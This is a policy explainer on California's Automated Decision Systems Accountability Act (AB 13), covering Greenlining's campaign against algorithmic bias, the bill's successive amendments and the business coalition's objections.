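# Vinhcent Le, the Greenlining Institute and California's Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act

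## Why did Vinhcent Le and Greenlining want a law on automated decisions?

Assembly Bill 13 (AB 13), the Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act of 2021, was a California bill about the software that state agencies use to help make decisions about people. Assemblymember Ed Chau, a Democrat from Monterey Park, introduced it in December 2020. The Greenlining Institute, an Oakland nonprofit that works for racial and economic justice, sponsored the bill, which in California means that it proposed the bill and campaigned for it. Vinhcent Le, a lawyer at Greenlining, helped write the bill, as Hernandez reported in *Programmers, Lawmakers Want A.I. to Eliminate Bias, Not Promote It*, and became its main public advocate. AB 13 never became law, but in 2023 the Legislature enacted one part of it, an inventory of high-risk systems, through a separate bill.

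An automated decision system (ADS) is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a human decision about a person. Governments use these systems to decide who qualifies for benefits, look for fraud and estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. AB 13 dealt with them during procurement, when an agency invites bids, compares them and awards a contract. Its supporters wanted agencies to ask, before signing, whether a system would have a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group, such as a race or a sex, whether or not anyone intended it.

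Greenlining was founded in 1993 and is named for the opposite of redlining, the practice by which banks refused to lend to communities of colour. Le worked there as technology equity counsel, on consumer privacy, broadband access and bias in algorithms. On 17 March 2021, while AB 13 was before the Assembly, the California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021) listed him as Assembly Speaker Anthony Rendon's designee on the privacy agency's first five-member board. Voters had created the agency the previous November to enforce the state's consumer privacy law. Le has since left both posts, and *Vinhcent Le*, a speaker's page from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives his later job as vice president for AI policy at TechEquity.

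### How bias gets in, and why it stays hidden

Greenlining set out its reasoning in its report *Algorithmic Bias Explained*, dated 23 February 2021. Le and Gissela Moya, a Greenlining technology fellow, probably wrote it together, since the report includes biographies of both under the heading "Authors". Governing's contributor page, *Vinhcent Le*, also calls him a co-author. However, Greenlining's web page for the report names only Le, as does the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021), an analysis of the bill.

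Moya and Le begin by explaining how a lender's program uses an applicant's age, income and ZIP code to predict how likely the applicant is to default. The lender approves or refuses the loan based on that prediction. The program often learns its rules from records of past cases, known as training data. If a bank has long charged unfairly high interest in a mostly Black ZIP code, a program trained on the bank's records can learn to charge more there too, even without data on anyone's race.

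Old data is only one source of bias. Moya and Le mostly blame the choices developers make, and seldom their motives. Somebody has to decide what the program should predict, and an employer who measures productivity by hours worked will give lower scores to women with heavier childcare duties. One hospital system used predicted spending to measure who needed extra care. Black patients typically use less health care than white patients, so they had to be sicker to qualify. Optum, the company behind that tool, objected, telling Tibken in *Concerns over biased algorithms grow as computers make more decisions*, an article for CNET, that the tool predicts cost without racial bias and that the provider never used it in this way to determine care. Moya and Le agree about the cost predictions but object to using cost as a measure of health.

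Accurate records can also mislead. When researchers applied PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen, to Oakland, it picked out Black neighbourhoods at twice the rate of white ones, although rates of drug use were similar. The arrest data showed where police had made arrests rather than where people used drugs. Gaps in the data can cause errors too. A program for reading chest X-rays did worse on women when they made up only a quarter of its training images, and the difference disappeared once researchers balanced the set. Some of these faults are evidently easy to fix if someone tests for them.

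People outside a company often can't tell whether its software discriminates. American civil-rights law recognises claims of disparate treatment, as when an employer's program rejects women because they are women, and of disparate impact, which may arise when a program rejects everybody under six feet tall. Either claim needs evidence, and a rejected applicant may not know that software played a part. On a podcast from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, recorded after AB 13 had stalled, Le said that a plaintiff needs statistics to prove discrimination and the company holds all the data. He contrasted this with the case of an American Express customer whose credit limit fell because of how other shoppers at the same Walmart behaved. Lending law required the company to give the man a reason, but Le argued that many newer firms can change a customer's terms without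 saying anything.

Moya and Le argue that a court could examine a program more reliably than a manager, who can lie about why he rejected a candidate or may not know. This holds if the court had the algorithm, the training data and the objective function, meaning the outcome that the designers set the program to predict or maximise. Their argument is optimistic about machine learning. As Cindy Cohn of EFF told Le, even the people running a system often cannot tell what it has picked up on. On the same podcast, Le also proposed collecting data on race and sex, anonymously if need be, and comparing how the system treats each group. This avoids much of the difficulty because it does not require looking inside the model.

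The Greenlining Institute report makes three recommendations:

- **Transparency and accountability.** Legislatures should require impact assessments, in which an agency or company evaluates how a system works and whom it may harm, and outside audits of the data. Regulators need the money and technical staff to use them, and the power to penalise.
- **Race-aware algorithms.** Deleting race from the data achieves little, because ZIP codes and schooling stand in for it, and deleting those too makes predictions worse. Moya and Le cite an experiment in which a race-aware admissions program could admit twice as many Black students as a race-blind one with no fall in the class's predicted grades.
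- **"Algorithmic greenlining".** Governments should use scoring systems to steer money towards places that discrimination has harmed. California already does so with CalEnviroScreen, which ranks some 8,000 census tracts by pollution, poverty, illness and similar measures, and over $3 billion in state funding has gone to disadvantaged communities since it came in.

AB 13 drew only on the transparency recommendation. No state procurement bill could remove the legal obstacle to race-aware design. Le told EFF that company lawyers warn engineers against any correction by race, because the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that a fire department had discriminated when it tried to redo a promotion test it thought unfair to firefighters of colour. CalEnviroScreen avoids this problem because it does not use race as a factor.

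### Michigan, Arkansas and Detroit

The campaign for AB 13 relied on three examples of government software, all from outside California.

Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, accused more than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. Many paid heavy fines, went bankrupt or lost their homes. People who appealed found that no human had overseen the process and that the charges were based on wrong or mismatched data. Moya and Le write that only 8% of the fraud charges survived on appeal, citing a 2016 state audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021), another staff analysis, gives the figure as under 8%, citing *Time*. The system cost the state $47 million.

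These numbers cover only the charges that people appealed, so they do not prove that all 40,000 people were innocent, although both committees' staff wrote that Michigan "wrongly accused" that many. Le later presented different figures in *Discrimination in Technology*, a set of slides from January 2022 (Gore-Mann and Le, 2022). The slides reproduced a *Guardian* headline about a state review that counted 20,000 false accusations and an error rate of 93%. By either count, the great majority of the cases examined were wrong. Le drew a lesson about how states buy such systems, telling EFF that a state spending that much on one needs a risk assessment of who could suffer from it, and that Michigan plainly had not tested enough.

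Arkansas introduced an algorithm to determine access to care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Hundreds of people lost home care, nursing visits or treatment. Legal Aid sued in 2016, arguing that the state had failed to notify those affected and that nobody could contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. Fewer than 5% of appeals succeeded. The company that built the algorithm found several coding and calculation errors only during the lawsuit, which suggests that Arkansas had been cutting care based on a program it could not check.

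Moya and Le write that a single error "negatively affected" an estimated 19% of Arkansas's Medicaid beneficiaries. In both the Assembly and Senate analyses, this became the stronger claim that 19% of beneficiaries had their benefits wrongly cut. All three documents cite the same 2018 article in *The Verge*.

More than 25 cities use the Market Value Analysis, software that sorts neighbourhoods by the strength of their property markets, based on data such as house prices, vacancies and foreclosures. Its developer encourages cities to invest in stronger areas first. The software worked as intended in Detroit, where officials used it to justify cutting off water and sewerage and withholding redevelopment money in "weak markets", which were the city's poorest and Blackest neighbourhoods. Moya and Le, who take this account from a 2020 article by S. Safransky, object that redlining had itself pushed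 those house prices down. A city that adopts such a tool is also accepting a judgement about who deserves investment, which it can easily mistake for a measurement.

Moya and Le concede, as the campaign's shorter documents do not, that they found no evidence that Michigan's or Arkansas's system made more mistakes about Black residents than white ones, or about women than men. They call the two systems badly designed, which is different from calling them biased. Both systems still harmed people who had lost their jobs or needed care. But the report uses these cases to argue for a right to understand and contest a decision, which is separate from testing for disparate impact. Of the three cases, only Detroit's shows a racial pattern. An impact assessment could have documented that pattern, but officials might have gone ahead anyway, and AB 13 would have bound state agencies, not cities.

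Senate staff gave an example from California's CalWIN benefits system. Its coders had translated policy into software incorrectly, and the errors led to wrongful terminations of benefits, including the denial of Medicaid to foster children. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysis also quotes two Berkeley professors, Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, who argued in 2019 that an agency buying machine learning through ordinary procurement leaves policy choices to the vendor, with no public participation and no record of reasons. This is the fullest argument for acting when an agency buys a system, but it comes from the professors, not from Le.

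### What Le argued in public

The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Testifies on Automated Decision System Legislation in California* (2021) records that Le appeared for Greenlining as an expert witness before the Assembly privacy committee on 8 April 2021, when the bill passed 9–0. The other expert was Sara Jordan of the Forum, a privacy nonprofit, who testified that the contract stage was a suitable time for impact assessments. The Forum published her remarks in *Verbal Testimony* (Jordan, 2021). There appears to be no public transcript of Le's testimony, or of anything he may have said at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 13 July.

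Le did not sign either of the campaign's two best-known newspaper pieces. Chau and Debra Gore-Mann, Greenlining's chief executive, wrote *Shine some light in black box of algorithms used by government* for CalMatters, which argues that government should not make decisions about people's lives in a "black box". Moya wrote *Algorithmic racial and gender bias is real* for the *Sacramento Bee* when the bill still covered private businesses.

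Le told Tibken in February 2021 that the early version of AB 13 might fail because it was too broad, and that Greenlining hoped to narrow it to government algorithms first and so set an example for the country. The focus on state purchasing was therefore partly tactical. Once the bill had narrowed, Le said in the Greenlining Institute's *California State Assembly Advances Groundbreaking Legislation to Limit Algorithmic Bias* (2021), a press release of 1 June, that inaccurate and biased government AI costs taxpayers millions and erodes trust in government. When the Senate committee approved the bill, he said in the Greenlining Institute's *Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act Passes Key Committee* that agencies must understand the risks when they buy high-risk algorithms. The Greenlining Institute's *Assembly Bill 13 (Chau)*, a fact sheet with Le as its contact, adds that Canada and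 the European Union already required assessments of high-risk public systems.

Le did not accuse developers of malice, and told Tibken that most of them "are just taking shortcuts". Hernandez asked him about Bob.ai, a program for housing vouchers whose developer had chosen to let tenants search without giving identifying details. Le welcomed the decision but said that the public could not rely on small groups of people to make choices affecting thousands, and that auditors needed an agreed method. On the EFF podcast, his answer to officials who feared blame if they assessed a system badly was "that's your job". He also said that advocates wanted the public involved in designing these systems, but that none of them, himself included, had worked out what that would look like.

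By January 2022, when Gore-Mann and Le presented their slides to California's task force on reparations for African Americans, they had divided their proposals by urgency. Audits, new civil-rights protections and algorithmic greenlining were for the medium and long term. The short-term list began with an inventory of the high-impact systems already in government, and also included risk assessments, tests for disparate impact, disclosures and more expertise at oversight bodies. Le wanted the inventory because, he told EFF, nobody can tell where to ask for more transparency until the state knows whether its police use facial surveillance or its courts use sentencing algorithms.

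## What would AB 13 have required?

AB 13's requirements depended on the version of the bill, although its title hardly changed. Chau's earliest drafts would have made software companies test their products for bias. In March 2021 he replaced those duties with rules for state purchasing. In June he made the main rule optional and added the inventory that Le put first in 2022.

### The drafts for software companies

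The first attempt was the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2269* (2020), which Chau introduced on 14 February 2020. It would have applied to any "digital or software company" that created or distributed an automated decision system. The company would have had to test the system for bias continually during development and use, and carry out an impact assessment to determine whether the system had a disproportionate adverse impact on a protected class, whether it served a legitimate interest, and whether some alternative or modification would do less harm. American courts follow much the same steps in disparate-impact cases.

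Each year the company would have reported the results to the Department of Business Oversight, the state's financial regulator. After any significant change to the system, it would have had 60 days to repeat the assessment and report the new results. A company that failed to report would have received a written notice and had another 60 days to do so before facing a civil penalty. The bill did not set the amount of the penalty. AB 2269 died in the Assembly privacy committee.

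Chau introduced AB 13 on 7 December 2020 with nearly the same duties as AB 2269. The regulator had a new name, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, and the first reports were due by 1 March 2023. AB 2269 had required only a summary of each assessment, whereas AB 13 listed what the report had to cover, including the system's data, any testing and a plan to address disparate impact. The Office of Assemblymember Ed Chau's *Assembly Bill (AB) 13*, a fact sheet on this draft, cites the pandemic as a reason for urgency. Unemployment and the need for financial help were rising, and Chau's office expected banks, employers and police to turn to AI as they offered more services without personal contact.

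The December draft defined a business as a software company that made or distributed an automated system. This was narrower than the law described by Moya and by O'Melveny's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2020), a law firm's alert, which both said it was for businesses that use such systems. A bank that bought its credit-scoring program would apparently have had no duties under the draft, while the program's maker would have had to do all the testing and reporting. The range of systems covered was very broad, because the draft had no high-risk threshold and included any computation that made or assisted a decision affecting people. Only the regulator could have enforced the bill, since, as O'Melveny noted, it gave individuals no right to sue.

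### The purchasing rules of March 2021

The California Legislature's *2021 Bill Text CA A.B. 13* (2021) contains the amendments of 25 March, which struck out the whole December draft and put a different bill in its place. The new bill applied to state agencies buying high-risk systems and to the companies bidding to supply them. A company that sold only to private customers no longer had any duties. A purchase would have gone like this:

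1. By 1 January 2023, the Department of Technology publishes guidelines for recognising the systems that the law covers.
2. An agency invites bids, and every bidder includes an impact assessment. A bid without one is not "responsive", the procurement term for a bid that meets the terms of the invitation, and the agency rejects it.
3. The agency awards the contract to the "most value-effective" proposal, which means looking at the bidder's efforts to prevent disparate impact as well as the price.
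4. Within 10 days of the award, the agency files an accountability report with the Department of Technology.
5. Within 30 days of the award, the Department publishes both documents on its website, without any trade secrets, and keeps them there for as long as the contract runs.

California usually gives a contract to the "lowest responsible bidder", the cheapest firm capable of doing the work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that agencies buying information technology could already choose on value instead. The law did not define value, but it suggested factors such as quality, reliability and the supplier's record. AB 13 would have added two factors for high-risk systems. One was how well the bidder had worked to prevent disparate impacts. The other was the quality of its internal policy for finding and reducing bias, including how it would respond to evidence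 of bias during the contract.

An agency could therefore have justified paying more for a better-tested product. But the bill did not specify how much weight the new factors should carry, so the agency would have decided that when it wrote its evaluation criteria. The bill also did not forbid an agency to buy a system with a known disparate impact. Cities and counties could have adopted the same approach, even where other laws required them to take the lowest bid.

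AB 13 would have required the bidder and the agency each to write a document, because the bidder can explain how its system works but only the agency can explain how it plans to use the system.

| Subject | Impact assessment (bidder, before the award) | Accountability report (agency, after the award) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, vendor and version; capabilities, including foreseeable ones outside the proposed use | Name, vendor and version |
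| Purpose | Decisions the system can make or support; benefits over alternatives, with any research | Decisions it will make or support; whether it serves reasonable objectives and a legitimate interest |
| Workings and data | How inputs relate to outputs, and the limits on what users can infer | Data going in and coming out; how the agency will collect, process, store and share it |
| Testing | Steps taken to test for privacy, security, inaccuracy and bias | Any procedures for regular audits |
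| Disparate impact | Potential impacts; the bidder's policies for identifying them | Potential impacts; a detailed plan for finding and minimising them |
| Use | Best practices for deployment, expertise and data handling | Who will use the system, when and under what rules; how staff will come to understand its criteria and their weights |
| The public | No specific item | Consultation held or planned; whether people can see results, correct them or object |
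| Cost | No specific item | Purchase and running costs, any savings, and the cost of alternatives |

Neither document was an independent audit. The bidder had to describe the steps it had taken to test the system, but the bill did not require any particular test or an outside tester, and a bidder that had done very little could apparently say so. The March draft replaced the December draft's requirement that companies test for bias with a requirement that they disclose what testing they had done. The Senate Judiciary Committee later reported the supporters' view that the assessment was essentially a worksheet to make businesses and agencies examine a system closely. Its staff added that an assessment could involve internal or third-party audits but that the bill did not require them. The agency also had to describe any public consultation but did not have to hold one.

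The accountability report would have come too late to prevent a bad purchase, because the agency would already have awarded the contract. The bill gave the Department of Technology no express power to reject a weak report and set no penalty for submitting one. It would have made the agency commit in writing to a plan for dealing with disparate impact, which outsiders could later cite. The report would also have told the Department about purchases it had not reviewed itself, since it can delegate approval to other agencies.

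The trade-secret exception limited what the Department had to publish, but did not excuse a bidder from explaining its system to the agency. Assembly committee staff argued that the government should not use a company's "black-box mechanism" for important decisions if the company could not give the agency enough information for an assessment.

Consumer Reports thought the March version too weak and offered to support it only if it was amended. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the group wanted a ban on AI profiling in decisions about access to basic services such as housing and healthcare, and an authority to judge the assessments independently. It also wanted the bill to cover systems that agencies built themselves and to require vendors to tell agencies whenever they significantly changed their algorithms. The December draft had required a new assessment after such a change,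 but the March draft dropped that requirement, even though an update can change how a system treats people.

### What changed in June

The bill left the Assembly on 1 June in much the same form. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Suspense Results May 20 2021* (2021) records one change, a clarification of the definition of ADS. Techwire's *Tech innovation bills focus on automation data breaches*, a news summary of bills that had just passed their first house, still lists the value-effective rule. The Greenlining Institute announced on 1 June that AB 13 would "encourage businesses and public entities" to test for bias, but the general duties on business had been removed from the bill in March.

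The Senate amendments of 24 June weakened the procedure at almost every step. From 1 January 2023, an agency would only have had to "encourage" bidders to include an impact assessment, and a bid without one would now have been valid. Business groups still objected. In *AB 13 (Chau) Public Contracts* (2021), a letter to senators, the California Chamber of Commerce predicted that the assessment would become "a de facto requirement" because bidders without one would be at a disadvantage. That might have happened at a careful agency, but the amendments also removed the value-effective rule, so nothing in AB 13 required an agency to prefer a bidder that had included an assessment. The general law on technology purchases would still have allowed that preference.

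The later version dropped the separate accountability report, which would have contained the agency's plan for reducing disparate impact, its comparison of costs and its account of public consultation. Instead, the agency had 30 days to send the Department of Technology a copy of the winner's assessment, "if any", with a statement on whether people could see the system's results and object to them. The statement also had to cover whether people could get an explanation of a decision in lay terms, which the March version had not mentioned. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff read the bill as requiring this statement only if the winner had supplied an assessment.

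Publishing an assessment on the Department's website became optional, and the Department would have had to keep a company's trade secrets, proprietary information and intellectual property confidential. It would also have had to write a sample assessment for bidders to follow.

The June version went further than the March one in one respect: it would have required the Department to inventory every high-risk system that state agencies were using, developing, buying or considering by 30 June 2023, and to report the inventory to the Legislature a month later. The inventory would have included programs that agencies were already running or had written themselves, which the March rules did not cover because they applied only to new contracts.

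Greenlining accepted the changes. In its June fact sheet, it wrote of "encouraging" developers and agencies to complete assessments, but still called the bill the first statewide accountability framework for high-risk public algorithms. In a July Greenlining press release, Le said that the bill "takes key first steps", which is a fair description of what remained of it.

### Which systems counted?

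The March version defined an automated decision system as a computational process that "issues a score, classification, recommendation, or other simplified output". The output also had to support or replace human decision-making and materially affect people. The definition covered processes that used ordinary statistics as well as those that used machine learning.

"Simplified output" meant "output composed of fewer dimensions than the respective inputs used to generate it". For example, a program that uses a person's age, income and schooling to produce one risk score turns three dimensions into one. Business groups complained that a calculator also does this when it adds 1 and 2 to get 3. Assembly committee staff replied that the numbers all lie in the same dimension, just as joining a one-inch string to a two-inch string gives three inches of length. That reply is doubtful, because data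 scientists normally count each input variable as a dimension, even if all of them measure length. Calculators were excluded because the bill also required a material effect on people.

By 24 June the bill excluded tools that do not "automate, support, or replace" human decisions, and it listed calculators, spreadsheets, databases, firewalls, antivirus software and junk-email filters as examples. This wording left unclear whether the bill covered a spreadsheet that an agency used to rank applicants for a benefit, because such a spreadsheet does support a decision.

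A system also had to have a "high-risk application", and in March any one of four tests was enough:

- It posed a significant risk to privacy or security, or had the potential to produce inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions, considering how new the technology was and the context of its use.
- It affected someone's legal rights, health and well-being, or economic, property or employment interests, or "otherwise significantly" affected a person.
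- It involved personal information about a significant number of people concerning characteristics such as race, religion, health or criminal record.
- It met further criteria that the Department of Technology set by regulation.

Assembly committee staff thought the wording came partly from the European Union's data protection law, which also requires impact assessments for risky uses of personal data. In June Chau narrowed the list slightly, deleting the phrase about otherwise significant effects and requiring that a system be "likely" to produce biased or inaccurate decisions, where before the potential was enough.

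He agreed to narrower definitions for the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 13 July. Under the new wording, set out in the committee's analysis, an ADS had to "substantially assist or replace" human *discretionary* decision-making. The first phrase excluded tools that play a minor part in a decision. The word "discretionary" could have mattered more, because much benefits software applies fixed rules that leave an official no choice. An agency might have argued that a benefits program like CalWIN was not an ADS.

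The four tests for high risk became two. A system qualified if its use was likely to have a high impact on a person's legal rights, health or economic interests, or if it was likely to pose a material risk of harm through its use of sensitive personal information about a significant number of people. The Department lost its power to add criteria, and the test based on likely bias was dropped. Dropping the bias test was probably an improvement, because an agency can usually tell how much is at stake in a decision before it buys a system, but may need the impact assessment to find out whether the system is biased.

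The July amendments also removed the requirement that bidders give advice on best practices, and required the Department to issue regulations, which had been optional. Committee staff had noticed that a single inventory in 2023 would miss everything agencies acquired afterwards, so the amended bill would have had the Department repeat it in 2025 and 2027.

### A worked example

A state agency that receives 10,000 applications a year for 2,000 job-training grants might want software that uses an applicant's work history, schooling and ZIP code to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely that person is to finish a course. The software would be a high-risk system under both the March and June versions of the bill because it reduces several kinds of information to one score, the agency would use that score to choose between applicants, and the grant affects their economic interests.

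Two companies bid. Company A is cheaper and has never compared the scores of men and women. Company B has compared them using past applications and found that women score eight points lower on average, perhaps because earlier trainees with small children often dropped out. Company B advises the agency not to reject anyone on the score alone.

Under the March version, both companies must submit an impact assessment. The agency learns about the eight-point gap from B's assessment and, if A is honest, learns from A's that nobody has looked for one. It can choose B despite the higher price because B has done more to prevent disparate impact. But it might instead choose A, because only B's assessment reports a problem. The bill relied on officials to understand that an untested system may have the same gap or a worse one.

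Suppose the agency picks B. Within 10 days it reports that staff will read every application scoring below 50, that it will compare awards to men and women every three months, and that rejected applicants can write to a named office. It also compares the cost of the software with that of scoring by hand. By the thirtieth day the public can read both documents, perhaps without B's formula if that is a trade secret. A woman who is denied a grant can find out that software scored her application, that it tends to score women lower, and that she can object to the named office. She may not learn her own score, because the agency has to describe what access people have to results but does not have to give them any.

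Under the June version, the agency encourages both companies to submit an assessment. A declines and wins on price. The agency then knows only what A chose to tell it and what its staff thought to ask about, and it has no assessment to send to the Department. The public learns nothing from the purchase. If B submits an assessment and wins, the agency forwards it to the Department within 30 days and explains how applicants can object. The Department may publish the assessment but doesn't have to. AB 13 does not require the agency to write down what it will do about the gap.

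The inventory would still include the software if the agency was using or considering it by the end of June 2023, and legislators would learn of it that July. But the bill did not specify what the inventory had to record about each system, so the entry might not mention the difference between men's and women's scores. If the agency first considered the software in autumn 2023, the only inventory required by the June version would omit it, and under the July amendments it would first appear in 2025.

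## Why did business groups oppose AB 13, and how did it stall?

By July 2021 AB 13 no longer required software companies to do anything, but 28 business groups still opposed it, including all 26 that had opposed it in April. The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, led the opposition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of opponents includes technology groups such as TechNet and the Internet Association, and associations of banks, credit unions, mortgage lenders, insurers, carmakers, advertisers, grocers and truckers. CDIA, a trade association for companies that deal in consumer data, records that CalChamber organised a first letter against the bill in March and a second on 2 April, a week after Chau had limited the bill to state purchasing.

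Grocers and truckers seldom sell scoring software to the state, so they probably opposed the bill because they feared that later laws on private business would copy its definitions. They had some reason to fear this, since Chau's first drafts had covered private companies and Le had said in February that Greenlining hoped to start with government and set an example.

Nine organisations supported the bill in July, including Greenlining, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Collaborative and the California chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. Most of the recorded replies to the business coalition came from committee staff rather than these groups. Chau chaired the Assembly privacy committee, so its staff were analysing their own chair's bill.

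### Did the definition cover a calculator?

The coalition wrote in April that the definition of an automated decision system "literally encompasses all of computing, including calculators". The dispute was over how to count dimensions under the rule that a system's output must have fewer dimensions than its inputs. The coalition counted variables, as data scientists normally do, while staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted kinds of quantity, such as length.

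Staff wrote that their reading matched both computer science and everyday speech, as in "the dimensions of a room". The room is a bad example for them because it has three dimensions even though all three are lengths.

The staff's reading would still have covered calculators, because dividing kilometres by hours to get a speed turns two kinds of quantity into one. It would also have exempted software that the bill's supporters cared about. A program that adds up a family's wages from several jobs and gives a caseworker the total handles only dollars, so the bill would not have covered it, even if it added the wages wrongly and the family lost its benefits.

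So the staff's answer is wrong, but the coalition was also exaggerating, because the requirement of a material effect on people excludes nearly all uses of calculators. Read literally, though, the March definition did cover a calculator that a caseworker uses to work out someone's monthly benefit.

Chau's June amendments dealt with the problem more directly by naming calculators among the exempt tools. In a 15 July letter to senators, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the exemption was "just a restatement of the definition with the word 'not' inserted". This was mostly fair, because the bill exempted tools that do not support human decisions, which the definition already left out, and then added some examples. The coalition said that agencies and contractors still could not be certain which software the bill covered. Supporters replied that the Department of Technology could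 issue more detailed guidance.

In its letter, the coalition attacked the June wording on the day the Judiciary Committee's narrower definition appeared in print. The narrower wording did not satisfy the coalition either. In a 3 September article on its own news site, CalChamber (2021) called the definition in the 15 July version "fundamentally broken". By contrast, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, Sara Jordan, the expert who testified beside Le in April, had praised the sponsors for amending the definition in March.

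### Was every system "high-risk"?

One of the March tests for a high-risk system was whether it could produce inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions. The coalition pointed out that every computer system can be inaccurate. It added that "biased" could describe a sensible rule, such as one that favours first-time applicants over repeat applicants.

Assembly staff admitted that some inaccuracy is inevitable, but replied that harmless errors would not count because the bill required agencies to consider the novelty of the technology and the nature, scope, context and purpose of the system. They also noted that the Department of Technology had to publish guidelines by January 2023.

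This reply is only partly convincing, because the bill listed factors to consider but did not say how much risk was too much. Until the guidelines came out, an agency official would have had to guess whether the law applied. Chau seems to have accepted the criticism, since he first changed "potential" to "likely" and then dropped the test. The coalition's July letter does not mention the definition of high risk, which makes this the objection that changed the bill most.

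### Trade secrets and admissions

In April the coalition said the impact assessments were so broad that companies might have to reveal trade secrets to win contracts. It said the risk was greatest with local agencies, and accused some of them of making unreasonable demands for companies' intellectual property. Assembly staff answered that AB 13 did not require local agencies to ask for assessments, and that Chau had already exempted trade secrets from publication after similar complaints about an earlier version.

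By July the coalition had a different worry, the bill's requirement that an assessment describe any potential disparate impact on groups protected by the Unruh Civil Rights Act. That law guarantees Californians equal treatment by businesses, whatever their race, sex, religion or disability. The coalition argued that a company would have "to essentially admit to potential violations" of the Act, and that nothing in the bill would keep the assessment confidential.

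The second half of that claim was wrong about trade secrets and other proprietary information, which the June version required the Department to keep strictly confidential. It was right about non-proprietary test results, which the Department could publish. The bill used the Act as a list of protected characteristics and did not require a company to say whether it had broken the Act. A finding that women score lower than men is not an admission of illegal discrimination, though a company's lawyers might still prefer not to put it in writing.

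Senate staff answered that the coalition seemed to prefer leaving such harms unexamined, that a bidder who found a problem could fix it before bidding, and that if nobody could fix it, the other bidders would probably have the same problem and nobody would be at a disadvantage. The last answer holds only if every bidder has looked for problems, which the bill did not require. The best solution was to make every bidder submit an assessment, and staff came close to it when discussing another objection.

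### Delay, cost and small firms

The coalition also predicted that the March version would slow purchasing for agencies and vendors, increase agencies' workloads and raise the price of bids. It said smaller businesses without the money or staff for the extra paperwork would be "left unable to compete".

Assembly staff conceded most of this. They thought purchases of high-risk systems would probably take longer and cost more than awards to the lowest responsible bidder. But they argued that the delay would apply only where a bad system could seriously hurt people, and that the state already checks whether a bidder is "responsible", meaning capable of doing the work. A company whose system is inaccurate or biased arguably fails that check. Staff also expected the state to save money on lawsuits and correcting wrong decisions.

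Nobody quantified any of this, and the Assembly analysis lists the bill's fiscal effect as "Unknown". Michigan's fraud-detection system suggests how expensive a failure can be. Senate staff wrote that it cost the state millions of dollars in lawsuits on top of its $47 million price. But the bill's supporters would need to show that an assessment would have caught the system's errors. A vendor unaware of the errors could have filled in the form without mentioning them.

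Assembly staff did not answer the point about small firms, one of the coalition's better arguments. A start-up bidding for its first contract cannot spread the cost of testing and legal review over many contracts, as a large vendor can. The June amendments required the Department to provide a sample assessment, which might have helped because a small company could have followed it without hiring a consultant.

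### The "encouraged" assessment

After Chau made the assessment optional, the coalition thanked him but continued to oppose the bill. It argued that the assessment would still be compulsory in practice and that this would discourage companies from bidding, but it did not name any company that would decline to bid.

Senate staff noted that the opponents wanted the provision removed, but that making the assessment mandatory would also meet their objection. A mandatory assessment would have treated all bidders alike, but it would also have brought back the compulsory paperwork that the coalition had opposed in April. Since the coalition rejected both compulsory and voluntary assessments, Chau probably could not have won its support with any bill that kept them.

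### Waiting for the privacy agency

The coalition's last argument was that lawmakers should wait for the California Privacy Protection Agency, on whose board Le sat. The state's 2020 privacy law required the new agency to write rules on automated decision-making, including what a business must tell people about the logic of its decisions and their likely outcome. The coalition thought the agency could settle on a definition in consultation with everyone affected, and that AB 13 might interfere by putting a different one into law.

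Senate staff responded in a footnote that the passage the coalition had quoted concerned people's rights to information about businesses' use of automated decisions and to opt out of it. AB 13 concerned what state agencies bought. Waiting for the agency, which did eventually adopt rules for businesses, would therefore not have given state agencies any purchasing rules. The coalition had a better case on the narrower point about definitions, because a vendor selling the same program to a bank and to the state might have had to work with two different definitions.

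### Consumer Reports wanted a stronger bill

Consumer Reports, by contrast, criticised the March version for not going far enough. It asked for a ban on some uses, notice of changes to algorithms, independent review and coverage of systems that agencies built themselves. It liked the public assessments, which it said might make agencies ask whether a system distributed services more fairly or only more efficiently.

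The ban was the biggest departure from Greenlining's approach. AB 13 let an agency with the required information buy any system, whereas Consumer Reports thought some uses were unacceptable however well the vendor documented them. A task force or other independent authority would also have decided which vendors should get contracts. This would have added the outside check that the March version lacked, but it would have taken the choice of vendor away from the agency that had to use the product, and the reviewers would have needed funding.

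Chau's amendments instead weakened the bill. They partly adopted only one of the four proposals, the coverage of agencies' own systems. The June inventory would have listed those systems, but agencies would not have had to assess them. The Senate committee's list of supporters for the amended bill does not include Consumer Reports.

### The votes, and what became of the bill

The Assembly passed AB 13 comfortably in 2021, and two Senate committees approved it after Chau had weakened it, so the coalition did not win a vote on the bill that year. The August 2022 votes in the table were on an unrelated bill with the same number.

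| Date | Body | Vote | What the bill was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2021 | Assembly privacy committee | 9–0 | Automated decision systems |
| 20 May 2021 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 12–3 | Automated decision systems |
| 1 June 2021 | Full Assembly | 52–16 | Automated decision systems |
| By 13 July 2021 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 8–3 | Automated decision systems |
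| 13 July 2021 | Senate Judiciary Committee | Approved | Automated decision systems |
| August 2022 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 6–0 | Payments for wrongful convictions |
| 24 August 2022 | Full Senate | 34–0 | Payments for wrongful convictions |
| August 2022 | Full Assembly | 71–0 | Payments for wrongful convictions |

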